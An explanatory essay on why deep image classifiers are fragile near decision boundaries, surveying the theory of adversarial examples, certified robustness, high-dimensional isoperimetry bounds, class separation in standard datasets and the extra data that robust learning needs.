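# Why deep networks are fragile at decision boundaries, and what can be guaranteed about their labels

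## Why must every classifier jump somewhere?

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph or a computer file, and returns one label from a finite list. Many classifiers today are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple operations, called layers, whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network returns the labels that people have given to a large collection of inputs. A trained network can label new photographs of the same kind very accurately and still be fragile. Given a photograph that the network labels correctly, one can often compute a change to the pixels that is too small for a person to notice but changes the label. Researchers call resistance to such changes robustness, and many have tried to measure, improve or prove it.

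Classification involves three functions. The score function gives each class a number, such as 4.1 for "cat" and 3.9 for "dog". It is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the input changes the scores by as little as we like. The predicted class is the label with the largest score, here "cat". The true label function gives the correct class of an input, whatever the network predicts. Nobody can write this function down for photographs, so in practice people look at the picture and decide. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on provably robust networks, that the predicted class switches abruptly there, although the scores change smoothly.

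### The proof

Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022) prove in *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* that a classifier's predicted label can be continuous everywhere only if every input gets the same label. Because there are no labels between "cat" and "dog", a label is continuous at an input only if it stays the same throughout some small neighbourhood of that input. Take an image a labelled "cat" and an image b labelled "dog", and blend a gradually into b. At a fraction t of the way, each pixel has (1 − t) times its value in a plus t times its value in b, so every blend is itself a possible image. Let t* be the furthest point such that every blend before it is a "cat", and suppose the label is continuous along the whole path. Then t* is greater than 0, because a is a "cat" and so are the blends close to it. Continuity at t* gives the blend there the same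 label as the blends just before it, which are "cat", and gives that label to any blends just after it too. If t* is less than 1, it is therefore not the furthest point, and if t* is 1, then b is a "cat". Both contradict what we assumed, so the label must jump somewhere on the path.

The proof needs a connected input space, one that does not fall into separate pieces. The set of all possible images is connected because any image can be changed gradually into any other. *Instability of computer vision models is a necessary result of the task* (Turnbull and Čevora, 2023) states the result in its main text for compact spaces, but compactness is neither necessary nor sufficient. Two separate closed intervals together form a compact set, and a classifier that gives each interval its own label never jumps on that set. If real photographs form well-separated groups, the jumps can all fall in the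 empty space between the groups, where they do no harm.

Digital images take only finitely many values, so they form a grid of isolated points, but a classifier that gives images a and b different labels must still jump somewhere between them. We can turn a into b by changing one pixel by one grey level at a time, and at least one of these changes must alter the label.

A classifier could also avoid the jump by returning more than one label at once. Zhou and colleagues show that any robust approximation of a non-constant classifier must do this for some input. The tightest such approximation returns more than one label only on the decision boundary, which has zero volume in typical applications.

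Every classifier that uses at least two labels has differently labelled inputs that are arbitrarily close together. Turnbull and Čevora call this formal instability and treat it as harmless if the unstable region is small enough that a randomly chosen input is unlikely to fall in it. That concession matters because the title of their paper suggests something stronger. The topological argument shows that a boundary must exist, but it doesn't limit how far ordinary inputs can be from it.

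### A boundary on a line

Suppose a classifier takes an input x between 0 and 1 and computes the score 2x − 1. It answers "low" when the score is below 0 and "high" otherwise, so the decision boundary is at x = 0.5. The input 0.499 has a score of −0.002 and gets "low", while 0.501 has a score of 0.002 and gets "high". The inputs differ by 0.002 and the scores by 0.004, twice as much. This factor of 2 is the Lipschitz constant of the score, the largest factor by which a function can magnify the distance between two inputs.

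Two more quantities describe how close an input is to changing label. The margin is the distance from the input to the nearest input with a different predicted class. The score gap is the difference between the largest and second-largest class scores or, for a single score with a threshold at 0, the score's distance from 0. At x = 0.7, the margin is 0.2 and the score gap is 0.4. The table shows what happens to both when the score is multiplied by 1,000 at every input.

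| | Score 2x − 1 | Score 2,000x − 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant of the score | 2 | 2,000 |
| Scores at 0.499 and 0.501 | −0.002 and 0.002 | −2 and 2 |
| Score gap at x = 0.7 | 0.4 | 400 |
| Decision boundary | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Margin at x = 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The classifier gives every input the same label as before, but its apparent confidence changes. At x = 0.501, the usual formula for turning a score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), gives "high" a probability of 50.05% under the first score and about 88% under the second.

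The scores of real networks can also be rescaled in the other direction. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, observe that if a network's score function has Lipschitz constant L, dividing all the scores by L gives a function with constant at most 1 and the same boundary, accuracy and robustness. The boundary can still be complicated when the constant is small. Béthune and colleagues replaced the labels in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, with random ones and trained a network whose constant could not exceed 1. It reached 99.96% accuracy on the random labels, which requires dividing the input space almost image by image.

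For this reason, *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) treats the Lipschitz constant of the score as uninformative on its own and instead uses the average margin over the data, which rescaling does not change. The constant is still useful when the score gap is divided by it. A gap of 0.4 with a constant of 2 and a gap of 400 with a constant of 2,000 both give 0.2, and one family of guarantees is based on this ratio.

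### Measuring a small change

Unlike on a line, measuring distance between images requires choosing a norm, a rule that gives the size of a perturbation (a change added to an input) as a single number. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance. For example, suppose an image has four grey pixels with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If all four get lighter by 0.1, the perturbation has ℓ∞ norm 0.1 and ℓ2 norm √(4 × 0.01) = 0.2. If only one pixel changes, getting lighter by 0.2, both norms are 0.2.

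The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms of a change can differ more in larger images. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has images of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Changing every pixel by 0.1 still gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1, but the ℓ2 norm is 2.8. Turning a single pixel from black to white gives a norm of 1 in both cases. The radius ε is the size of the largest perturbation under consideration, so it is meaningful only when the norm is specified. Neither norm accurately measures what people notice, and Zhou and colleagues describe choosing an adequate measure as an open problem.

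For a fixed norm and radius, a prediction is stable if no perturbation within the radius changes it, whether or not the prediction is correct. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input, made from a real one by a small, well-crafted perturbation, on which the network gives the wrong output. This definition depends on the true label function as well as the network, because the perturbation must leave the correct label unchanged.

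A certificate is a radius within which a given prediction provably cannot change. It is a lower bound on the margin, often a loose one. A search for adversarial examples can give an upper bound, since finding a change of class at distance 0.3 shows that the margin is at most 0.3. If the search finds nothing, the margin may be large or the search may be poor.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs on which the prediction is both correct and stable at a given radius. Suppose the true label and the classifier's label both change at 0.5 on the line, and take the five test inputs 0.2, 0.4, 0.499, 0.6 and 0.9. Ordinary accuracy is 100%. At radius 0.05, the input 0.499 is too close to the boundary to count, so robust accuracy is 80%. At radius 0.15, only 0.2 and 0.9 count, so it is 40%. Researchers usually cannot compute robust accuracy exactly for a large network, so they report certified robust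 accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have a certificate of at least the given radius. Brau and colleagues note that this is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

A classifier that answers "high" to everything has no decision boundary, so all its predictions are stable at every radius, which is trivial to prove. Béthune and colleagues find that the average certificate over the inputs of one class, with errors counted as negative, is largest for the constant classifier that always names that class. Constant classifiers are useless, though, because their output carries no information about the input. On the five test inputs, the one that always answers "high" is right about 0.6 and 0.9, so its robust accuracy is 40% at any radius. At radius 0.35, the classifier that follows the true rule perfectly has a robust accuracy of 20%, because its prediction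 is stable only at 0.9. Robust accuracy at that radius requires predictions to stay the same even where the correct label changes.

### How the fragility came to light

The systematic study of these changes began in computer security, where people have a reason to evade classifiers. Early work on evading spam filters and similar systems dealt with linear classifiers and a few other simple types. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, gave a method for any classifier with a differentiable score. The method computes the gradient, which is the direction in which the score changes fastest, and moves the input a small step that way. It then repeats this, keeping the input within a maximum distance of the original.

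Their first demonstration altered a handwritten "3" so that a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary, labeled it a "7". They capped the total change at 5,000 grey levels, enough to turn about 20 pixels from black to white, so the alteration was visible. The second task was detecting malicious PDF files from keyword counts. Deleting content can break such a file, so they allowed only additions. Adding keywords leaves the harmful code in place, so the file's true label is still "malicious". Five to ten additions were almost always enough to make the linear classifier label a malicious file as harmless.

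Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade because their score was almost flat far from the boundary. The gradient there gave no usable direction, so the search by gradient descent stopped at once. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the search towards known legitimate files, it found inputs that evaded the networks too.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, independently found the same weakness in deep networks that classify photographs, with changes that were nearly invisible. For a given image and a chosen wrong label, they looked for the perturbation with the smallest ℓ2 norm that would produce that label while keeping every pixel within its permitted range. They could not solve this exactly, so they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the network's loss on the wrong label. They named the resulting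 inputs adversarial examples. In one set of pictures, AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled every altered photograph "ostrich". The typical (root-mean-square) change per pixel was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 grey levels.

Tests on handwritten digits show that a network's errors depend heavily on the direction in which an image is changed. One small network with a test error of 1.64% misclassified every training image under designed perturbations with an average size of 0.058 per pixel. Random noise of size 0.3, about five times as large, caused errors on only 5% of the images, so testing with noise alone would have made the network look robust.

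Linear classifiers in the same experiments failed under changes of similar size, so depth was not the cause, or at least not the only one. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) remarks that people had still often taken the results for a flaw specific to deep networks. The linear classifier that was hardest to fool needed an average change of 0.14. Szegedy and colleagues had trained it with an extreme penalty on large weights, which pushes a classifier towards giving every image the same label, and it mislabelled 20% of the test images.

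"Intriguing properties of neural networks" also looks for the source of the instability in the layers, calculating an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of each of AlexNet's eight weight layers. The product of these bounds is about 790,000. The paper correctly cautions that large bounds do not prove that adversarial examples exist, but it also says that small bounds guarantee there are none. A small bound protects an input only if the input's score gap is large enough relative to the bound. Dividing all the scores by 790,000 would make the bound small, but it would shrink the score gaps by the same factor and leave every adversarial example where it was.

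If a network's scores are continuous and one class leads by a positive gap at some input, that class also leads throughout a small ball around the input. The distance to the nearest adversarial example is therefore always positive. This means that adversarial inputs cannot literally be dense, as Szegedy and colleagues guessed at the end of their paper. They suggested that such inputs might be extremely rare and yet dense, like the rational numbers among the reals, so that one lies near virtually every test image. For the small digit network, the average distance was at most about 1.6 in the ℓ2 norm, roughly what it takes to turn two or three of the 784 pixels from black to white.

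## Why do ordinary inputs lie so close to a decision boundary?

The small digit-classification network that Szegedy and colleagues tested was far more sensitive to designed perturbations than to random noise. The simplest explanation uses only a linear score.

### Many small changes that add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* starts from a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. Suppose there are d values, each weight is either +m or −m, and we may change each value by at most ε. If we change every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by εmd. If we choose the signs at random, the changes mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about εm√d. The two perturbations have the same size in both the ℓ∞ and the ℓ2 norm, but the aligned one moves the score about √d times as far. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528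 values, so the factor is about 388. With weights of ±0.01 and a change of one grey level out of 255, the aligned perturbation moves the score by 5.9 and the random one by about 0.015.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argues that deep networks share linear models' sensitivity to small perturbations because designers build them from components that are linear over much of their range, to make training easier. It tests this idea with the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient of the training loss at an image and changes every pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. For a linear two-class classifier, this is exactly the worst perturbation of ℓ∞ norm ε. For a deep network, it should work well only if the network is close to linear near the image. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, the error rate of a linear classifier that distinguishes 3s from 7s rose from 1.6%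 to 99%. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The changes are easy to see, but people can still read the digits easily.

The linear explanation is disputed. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions and the score is exactly linear within each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its fast-gradient version usually lie in different regions, and that the path between them is less linear than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation, but it rules out only the literal version, in which one linear piece covers both inputs. The aligned perturbation still works if the gradient hardly changes along the path, which can happen even across many regions if each crossing changes the gradient only a little.

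A more serious gap in the linear argument is that it compares two kinds of perturbation without considering how far the score is from the threshold. For the classifier above, the smallest ℓ∞ change that flips the label is that distance divided by md. If the distance also grows in proportion to d, extra dimensions do no harm. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) give an example in which they enlarge the MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. This multiplies the ℓ2 norms of both the image and the perturbation by b. They prove that, after adjusting for this factor, the best achievable robustness is the same for the original and enlarged digits. Ordinary training still produced networks that were far easier to fool on the enlarged digits, which Shafahi and colleagues attribute to the weakness of the training process.

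### Why random noise misses the boundary

Suppose the decision boundary near an input is almost flat and the margin is r. The shortest way across is perpendicular to the boundary, but when the number of dimensions d is large, a random direction is nearly parallel to it. A random step of length t moves the input only about t/√d towards or away from the boundary, so the step must be about r√d long to cross. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) prove this in *Robustness of classifiers* for the ℓ2 norm and any classifier whose boundaries between pairs of classes curve little enough.

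Fawzi and colleagues also studied perturbations restricted to combinations of m randomly chosen directions. The smallest such perturbation that changes the label has size about r√(d/m), where d is the number of input dimensions and r is the size of the smallest perturbation in any direction that changes the label. An attacker confined to a random 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation only about ten times as large as r, which may still be hard to see in a photograph. They tested the formula on four trained image networks, using 1,000 images for each. For values of m from d down to d/100, the measured size was on average between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted size. This agreement suggests that the networks' decision boundaries are nearly flat at the scale of these perturbations.

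This makes noise tests unreliable for photographs too. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained a separate network for each pair of classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The median test accuracy was 95.8%, but a gradient-based attack could change the label of about 90% of the test images. Around each of these vulnerable images, they then drew 2,000 random perturbations with ℓ2 norms capped at a multiple of the successful attack's size.

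| Limit on the noise, relative to the attack | Vulnerable test images that any of 2,000 random perturbations changed |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.17% |
| 5 times | 2.57% |
| 10 times | 40.57% |

The attack succeeded on 94% and 97% of images for two standard networks for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Random noise up to ten times as large succeeded on only 2.5% and 1.4% of the vulnerable images.

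Sutton and colleagues prove that the chance of a random perturbation crossing a flat boundary falls exponentially with the dimension. On CIFAR-10, noise crossed the boundary surprisingly often compared with what would happen if it were flat. With 3,072 dimensions and noise ten times the size of the margin, each try would cross a flat boundary with a probability of about 1.5 in 100 million, so even 2,000 tries would almost never produce a crossing. Either the boundary bends towards many of the images, or their margins are smaller than the attack's estimates, which are only upper bounds.

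Training with random noise also gives little protection against adversarial examples. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, a digit classifier trained on images with ±ε noise in each pixel still got 86.2% of fast-gradient examples wrong, compared with 89.4% for one trained without noise. Training on fast-gradient examples, an early form of adversarial training, reduced the error rate to 17.9%. Sutton and colleagues likewise found on CIFAR-10 that training with large random noise barely reduced vulnerability and lowered accuracy substantially.

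### Rare errors in many dimensions

A boundary's flatness explains why noise misses it, but not why its distance r from an input is small. One possible explanation is isoperimetry, a property of some high-dimensional distributions in which almost every point is close to any set that isn't extremely small. Almost every input is then close to one that the classifier gets wrong, unless such errors are extremely rare. Some lower bounds on the size of robust networks also assume isoperimetry.

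The standard Gaussian distribution, in which every coordinate varies independently with mean 0 and variance 1, shows how it works. Suppose the inputs of one class follow this distribution and a classifier gets 1% of them wrong. We would like to know how far from the errors the other inputs can be. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains the tool for this, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Among all sets with a given probability, the inequality picks out the half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat surface, as the set with the least probability within any given distance of it. A half-space is therefore the best possible arrangement of the errors, and we can calculate with it directly:

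1. The half-space in which the first coordinate exceeds 2.33 has a probability of 1%.
2. The points within 2.33 of that half-space are those whose first coordinate exceeds 0, which is half of all inputs.
3. Any other set of errors with a probability of 1% has at least as many inputs within 2.33 of it. So at least half of all inputs lie within 2.33 of an error, whatever the classifier.

The dimension doesn't appear in this calculation, but it determines whether 2.33 is a small distance. A typical input has norm √d, which is about 55 for d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image. The distance to an error is therefore about 4% of the input's norm. Lowering the error rate increases this distance only slowly. At one error in a million it is 4.75, and at one in a billion it is 6.0, or 11% of the norm.

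Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested the idea in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (also known as "Adversarial Spheres"), using data they could describe exactly. The two classes were concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it correctly classified all 20 million test points. They then searched for errors by following the gradient while staying on the sphere, so that the true label could not change. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error they found was 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

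Gilmer and colleagues also prove a counterpart of the Gaussian result, that the average distance to an error on the inner sphere is at most about z/√n. Here n is the dimension and z is the threshold that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds with a probability equal to the error rate. For an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, the limit is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. They trained networks of three different designs on five amounts of data and found average distances close to this limit whenever they could measure the error rate. The network with no observed errors probably falls somewhat short of the limit. It classified ten million points on the inner sphere correctly, which puts its error rate below about 3 in 10 million. The limit for that rate is at least 0.22, while the network's average distance is 0.18.

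The bound sets no limit if the error rate is exactly zero. A simpler network with quadratic units, whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, learned to separate the spheres perfectly from the same 50 million points. When Gilmer and colleagues trained it on only a million points, it had an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰ and had adversarial examples. That rate is too small to detect by sampling, but it still limits the average distance to about 0.41.

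### Bounds for every classifier

Gilmer and colleagues start from an error rate. Shafahi and colleagues prove a stronger kind of result, which applies even to a classifier that makes no errors on the data. They treat images as points in a cube, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. Take any classifier, and any class to which it assigns at most half of the cube's volume. Let U be the highest density of that class's images compared with a uniform spread over the cube. Then a random image of the class is either misclassified or within an ℓ2 distance ε of a different predicted label, with probability at least

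1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

If the class fills the cube uniformly, U is 1, and the probability at ε = 1 is at least 99.97%. This distance is short compared with the cube's diagonal, which is about 55 for d = 3,072.

However, the formula's guarantee depends heavily on U. Suppose that each pixel value in a class is uniform over nine-tenths of its range. This seemingly mild restriction raises U to (1/0.9)^3,072, or roughly 10¹⁴⁰. The formula then guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 7.1, which is equivalent to changing every value by 0.13. Real images are far more concentrated, since neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. If the images of a class lie on a surface of lower dimension, U is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggest first adding a little noise to each image, which gives the class some volume and makes U finite, though not necessarily small.

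The bound also assumes that the classifier labels every point of the cube, including the vast majority that look like static. A classifier that may answer "don't know" can avoid the bound, although an attacker could still push images into the "don't know" region. The choice of norm also greatly affects what the bound guarantees. The same formula holds for the ℓ∞ norm, but an ℓ∞ distance of 1 allows every pixel to go from black to white. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 or less, the formula gives no guarantee even for a uniform class.

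This theorem is also hard to use as an explanation of why networks are fragile, because it applies to the true label function as well. Shafahi and colleagues count a nearby input as adversarial if its predicted label differs from the class of the original, even if the correct label has changed too. If dog photographs satisfied the theorem's assumptions with a small enough U, most of them would be within a tiny distance of an image that really isn't a dog. Invisible changes don't turn dogs into something else, so the classes that people recognise must be too concentrated for the bound to guarantee adversarial examples at that scale. A bound of this type can limit robustness only at distances where the correct label is fragile too.

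The theorem may still help explain why some datasets are harder than others. Shafahi and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 with MNIST digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels. Both have ten classes and about 3,100 dimensions, but networks for CIFAR-10 were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They attribute part of the difference to the greater variety of the photographs, which gives a smaller U. They call the question in their title "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the norm and the strength of the attacker, and nobody knows the exact distribution of real images.

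### Networks with random weights

Other theorems treat the weights as random instead of the inputs, so they hold for any fixed input, however the inputs are distributed. In the linear case, if the weight vector w points in a random direction, the score w·x typically has size ‖w‖‖x‖/√d, because a random vector is almost perpendicular to any given input. The distance to the boundary is the size of the score divided by ‖w‖, so it is typically ‖x‖/√d. For a 224 × 224 colour image, this is about a quarter of one percent of the image's norm.

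*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends this to ReLU networks, whose units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. It shows that at a fixed input the score is probably moderate and the gradient is not too small. The hard part of the proof is showing that the gradient hardly changes within a fairly large ball around the input, although it jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. The network is therefore nearly linear in that ball, so a step of relative size about 1/√d along the gradient flips the sign of the score.

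The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues assumes that the number of layers is fixed and that their widths don't differ exponentially. Earlier proofs required each layer to be much narrower than the one before, or covered only two layers, as in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021). *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) later dropped the condition on width. The condition on depth cannot simply be dropped too. Bartlett and colleagues show that if the number of layers grows as a suitable power of the input dimension, a random ReLU network computes an almost constant function, which has no adversarial examples because it hardly responds to the input.

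Daniely (2025) uses isoperimetry again in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks*. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position of an image. If the first layer's weights are random, applying the same rotation to the values at every position doesn't change the probabilities of the network's outputs. We can therefore treat the network as fixed and the input as a random rotation of the original. If the units are also odd functions, reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the score, so half of the rotations give positive scores and half give negative ones (ignoring scores of exactly zero). By isoperimetry, most rotated inputs are then close to one whose score has the opposite sign. The later layers can have any width and depth if the units are odd, but for ReLU units the theorem requires a fixed depth and random weights in every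 layer.

The size of Daniely's perturbation depends on the number of values at each position, not on the number of positions. Photographs have only three colour values per pixel, so the theorem allows a perturbation larger than the image itself. The theorem is informative only when each position has many values.

All these theorems describe untrained networks. Their decision boundaries are unrelated to the classes, and the score at an image is small because the weights were chosen without regard to images. Training changes this by rewarding large score gaps on the training examples. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay close enough to linear for their argument to apply. Daniely cites other work that proves adversarial examples exist in trained networks, but only in those with two layers.

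### Real classes are far apart

If fragility were unavoidable on real images, the most likely reason would be that images of different classes can be nearly identical. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tested whether they are by measuring the ℓ∞ distance from each image in four collections to the closest training image of another class. The collections included SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of the ImageNet classes.

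| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Radius ε usual in experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

A perturbed image can be within ε of two images from different classes only if those two images are at most 2ε apart. Every distance in the table is greater than 2ε, although the margin is small for SVHN (0.094 against 0.062). Yang and colleagues had to leave out three SVHN images and a handful from Restricted ImageNet, which were either duplicates with conflicting labels or extremely noisy.

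If any two classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can provably, in principle, have a robust accuracy of 100% at any radius below r. One such classifier assigns every input to the class with the closest member. An image moved by less than r is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so its label stays correct.

The result undercuts claims that accuracy and robustness must conflict because classes overlap or nearly touch. One well-known argument uses an artificial distribution in which the two classes form overlapping Gaussian clouds. Yang and colleagues point out that it applies only to perturbations at least as large as the distance between the centres of the clouds, whereas the usual radii for real images are much smaller than the distances between classes. Other researchers have estimated the lowest error any classifier could achieve under attack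 by using optimal transport, which finds the most efficient way to match the images of one class with those of another. According to Yang and colleagues, this estimate is zero for typical radii on standard datasets. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) also notes that such estimates for MNIST and CIFAR-10 are lower than the errors of the best defences.

The measurements have limits, some of which Yang and colleagues acknowledge. They cover finite collections of images, and a larger collection might contain closer pairs. The classifier in the proof also relies on every possible member of each class, whereas a real one has only the training images. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image can also be far from every other class and still be farther from the known examples of its own. This happens easily under the ℓ∞ norm, because two photographs of different dogs usually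 differ strongly in at least one pixel. Separation is therefore a poor guide to training. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) reports that the best radius for perturbing CIFAR-10 images during training was less than a fifth of the radius suggested by the measured separation.

The results about rare errors also hold when the classes are separated. The two spheres in Gilmer and colleagues' dataset are 0.3 apart, so a classifier with perfect robust accuracy exists at any radius below 0.15. Yet if a classifier gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about 0.10. The average can exceed that bound only if the classifier makes fewer errors.

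On real images, it seems possible to keep errors farther from typical inputs than ordinary networks do. Gilmer and colleagues cut the MNIST data with a flat surface across a direction in which the digits vary most. The set on one side contained 1% of the digits, and the average ℓ2 distance from a digit to that set was 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had an average distance of only 1.3 to its nearest error. In principle, a classifier could make about as many errors on these digits and keep them five times as far away on average.

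## What does a finite sample leave undecided about the boundary?

Robust classifiers for real images seem possible in principle, because images of different classes are far apart compared with the perturbations that fool networks. But a classifier is trained on only a finite number of labelled examples from each class, and many different boundaries fit those examples equally well.

### Gaps between examples

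Suppose inputs lie between 0 and 1, those below 0.5 are labeled "low" and those above it "high", and n examples are drawn uniformly at random. Any threshold between the largest "low" example and the smallest "high" one labels every example correctly. The nearest example on each side of 0.5 is about 1/n away on average, so this gap is about 2/n wide, or 0.002 with 1,000 examples. The data give no reason to prefer either label for an input inside the gap. Halving the gap takes twice as many examples.

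This calculation assumes that the classifier has a single threshold. Without such an assumption, the examples determine very little about the boundary. *How Can Deep Neural Networks Fail Even with Global Optima?* (Guan, 2024) shows this for the same problem with N evenly spaced examples. Guan constructs a ReLU network whose score is a row of spikes, reaching +1 at each "high" example and −1 at each "low" one. Between the spikes the score is exactly 0, so the network gives no answer there. The training loss is zero, the lowest possible, however narrow the spikes are. In one dimension the network needs more hidden units than there are examples, but in two dimensions 4,004 hidden units can fit a million examples on a grid. Guan doesn't claim that training finds such networks.

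We could instead ask for an example near every possible input. In one dimension, ten intervals of half-width 0.05 cover the range from 0 to 1. A square takes 100 boxes of that half-width, and a d-dimensional cube takes 10^d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so covering every possible image takes 10^3,072 boxes, while the training set has 50,000 images. Random examples cover the boxes less efficiently than carefully placed ones. In two dimensions, it takes an average of 519 random examples to get at least one in each of the 100 boxes.

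Real images occupy only a tiny part of the cube. If they lie on a smooth k-dimensional surface, the number of examples needed to cover it grows exponentially with k instead of d. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) cites estimates of slightly more than 10 dimensions for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet. Even 10^10 examples would be more than 100,000 times the size of the MNIST training set, so that set is far too small to cover the surface at this scale unless the surface is much smaller than a unit cube.

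The distance between classes also limits how gradual the jump can be. Suppose a score must be at least +1 on one class and at most −1 on the other, and the closest two members of different classes are δ apart. The score then changes by at least 2 over a distance δ, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 2/δ. *A Priori Estimates for Classification Problems Using Neural Networks* (E and Wojtowytsch, 2020) proves this bound and shows it is the best possible. The distance to the "−1" class minus the distance to the "+1" class, divided by δ, is a score that reaches it. Different classes in the CIFAR-10 training set are at least 0.212 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, so a constant of about 9.4 is enough to fit every training image.

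The training labels therefore don't force the score to be steep. However, computing this score requires storing all the training images, and a small network may be unable to approximate it. E and Wojtowytsch consider a grid with three points along each of d axes. The points are at least 1 apart, so a score with a Lipschitz constant of 2 can fit any labelling. But for at least one labelling, a network with one hidden layer needs weights with a combined size (by a standard measure) of at least 3^(d/2), which is 59,049 for d = 20.

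### Accurate from one example, but not robust

The covering argument requires labels everywhere, which is more than a learner needs if the classes have a simple shape. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, analyse one of the simplest cases, in which the two classes are Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, centred at θ and −θ. A typical coordinate of θ has size 1, and each coordinate of an example has noise with standard deviation σ. They let σ grow in proportion to d^(1/4), so that a single coordinate is nearly useless for telling the classes apart but all the coordinates together are enough.

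The learner takes one example, reverses its sign if it belongs to the second class, and uses the result as the weights w of a linear classifier. Suppose d = 10,000, σ = 5 and every coordinate of θ is +1 or −1. On a new example from the first class, the score w·x averages about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,550. The score is therefore almost never negative, so one example is enough to produce a very accurate classifier.

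An attacker who can change each coordinate by up to 0.25 can lower the score by up to 0.25 times the sum of the weights' absolute values. When the learner uses only one example, the weights contain all of that example's noise. Their average absolute value is about 4, so the worst attack lowers the score by about 10,200, enough to misclassify roughly half of all new examples. Averaging four examples halves the noise in each weight. The worst attack then lowers the score by only about 5,400, and the score's standard deviation falls to about 1,350, so fewer than one in 1,000 new examples is misclassified under attack.

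Averaging n examples leaves noise of size σ/√n in each weight. An attack of size ε is harmless only if εσ/√n is well below 1, so n must be well above ε²σ². Because σ² grows in proportion to √d, n must too. Schmidt and colleagues prove that some multiple of ε²√d examples is enough for ε up to 1/4. They also prove that with about log d times fewer examples, every learning algorithm has an expected error under attack close to one half, which is no better than a classifier that ignores its input.

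The proof of this lower bound treats θ as random. The learner's best estimate of θ after seeing the examples is a vector z. The attacker subtracts z from new examples of the first class and adds z to those of the second. Given what the learner knows, the altered examples of both classes have the same distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart. The attack is allowed as long as no coordinate of z exceeds ε. This is likely when there are few examples, because they contain little information about any single coordinate. The attacker doesn't need to know which classifier the learner chose.

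A robust classifier exists in this model, but the learner doesn't have enough information about θ to find it. If the learner knew θ and used it as the weights, the attack in the example above would lower the score by only 2,500, from an average of 10,000 with a standard deviation of 500.

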